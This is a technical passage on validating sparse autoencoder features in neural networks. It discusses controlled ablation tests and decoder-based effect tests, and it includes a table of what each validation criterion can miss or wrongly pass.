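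Ablation is more informative with a control. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the network's weights to predict which output tokens each latent promotes, and selected latents whose top tokens were closely related. They deleted each selected latent where it fired most strongly and measured the change in the score of its top token. As a control, they deleted another latent of matched size that fired at the same position. The selected latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

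This shows that the predicted effect reaches the output, but the selection almost guarantees a larger effect than the control's. Any direction that aligns with a token's output weights should change that token's score, whether or not the network represents a feature along it. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random directions can also score well on causal tests.

Effect tests complement shape tests because they check the decoder. Shuffling an SAE's decoder columns leaves every activation histogram unchanged but would make most latents fail Liu and Deng's test. A histogram of pre-activations shows how clearly the encoder separates tokens with the feature from those without it.

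### What each criterion can get wrong

| Criterion | What it can miss | What it can wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence across seeds | Rare features that only some runs find | Blends that lower the loss in every run |
| Matches in larger dictionaries | Features that larger dictionaries split | Latents with roughly the right direction that fail to fire on many tokens |
| Recurrence across datasets | Features that are rare in one dataset | Blends of features that are correlated in both datasets |
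| Latent scaling | Artifacts unrelated to differences between the two models | A blend of features that only one model has |
| Knockoffs | Features unrelated to the task, or that duplicate other latents | Artifacts that help to predict the label |
| Ablation importance | Features split over many latents, or unused in the test text | Seed-dependent pieces of one very large component |
| Effect on predicted tokens | Features that don't promote particular tokens | Any direction aligned with a token's output weights |
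| Second mode | Weak or graded features | Blends, very common tokens and outlier tokens |
| Heavy tail | Features that are often active | Nearly dead latents and outlier tokens |
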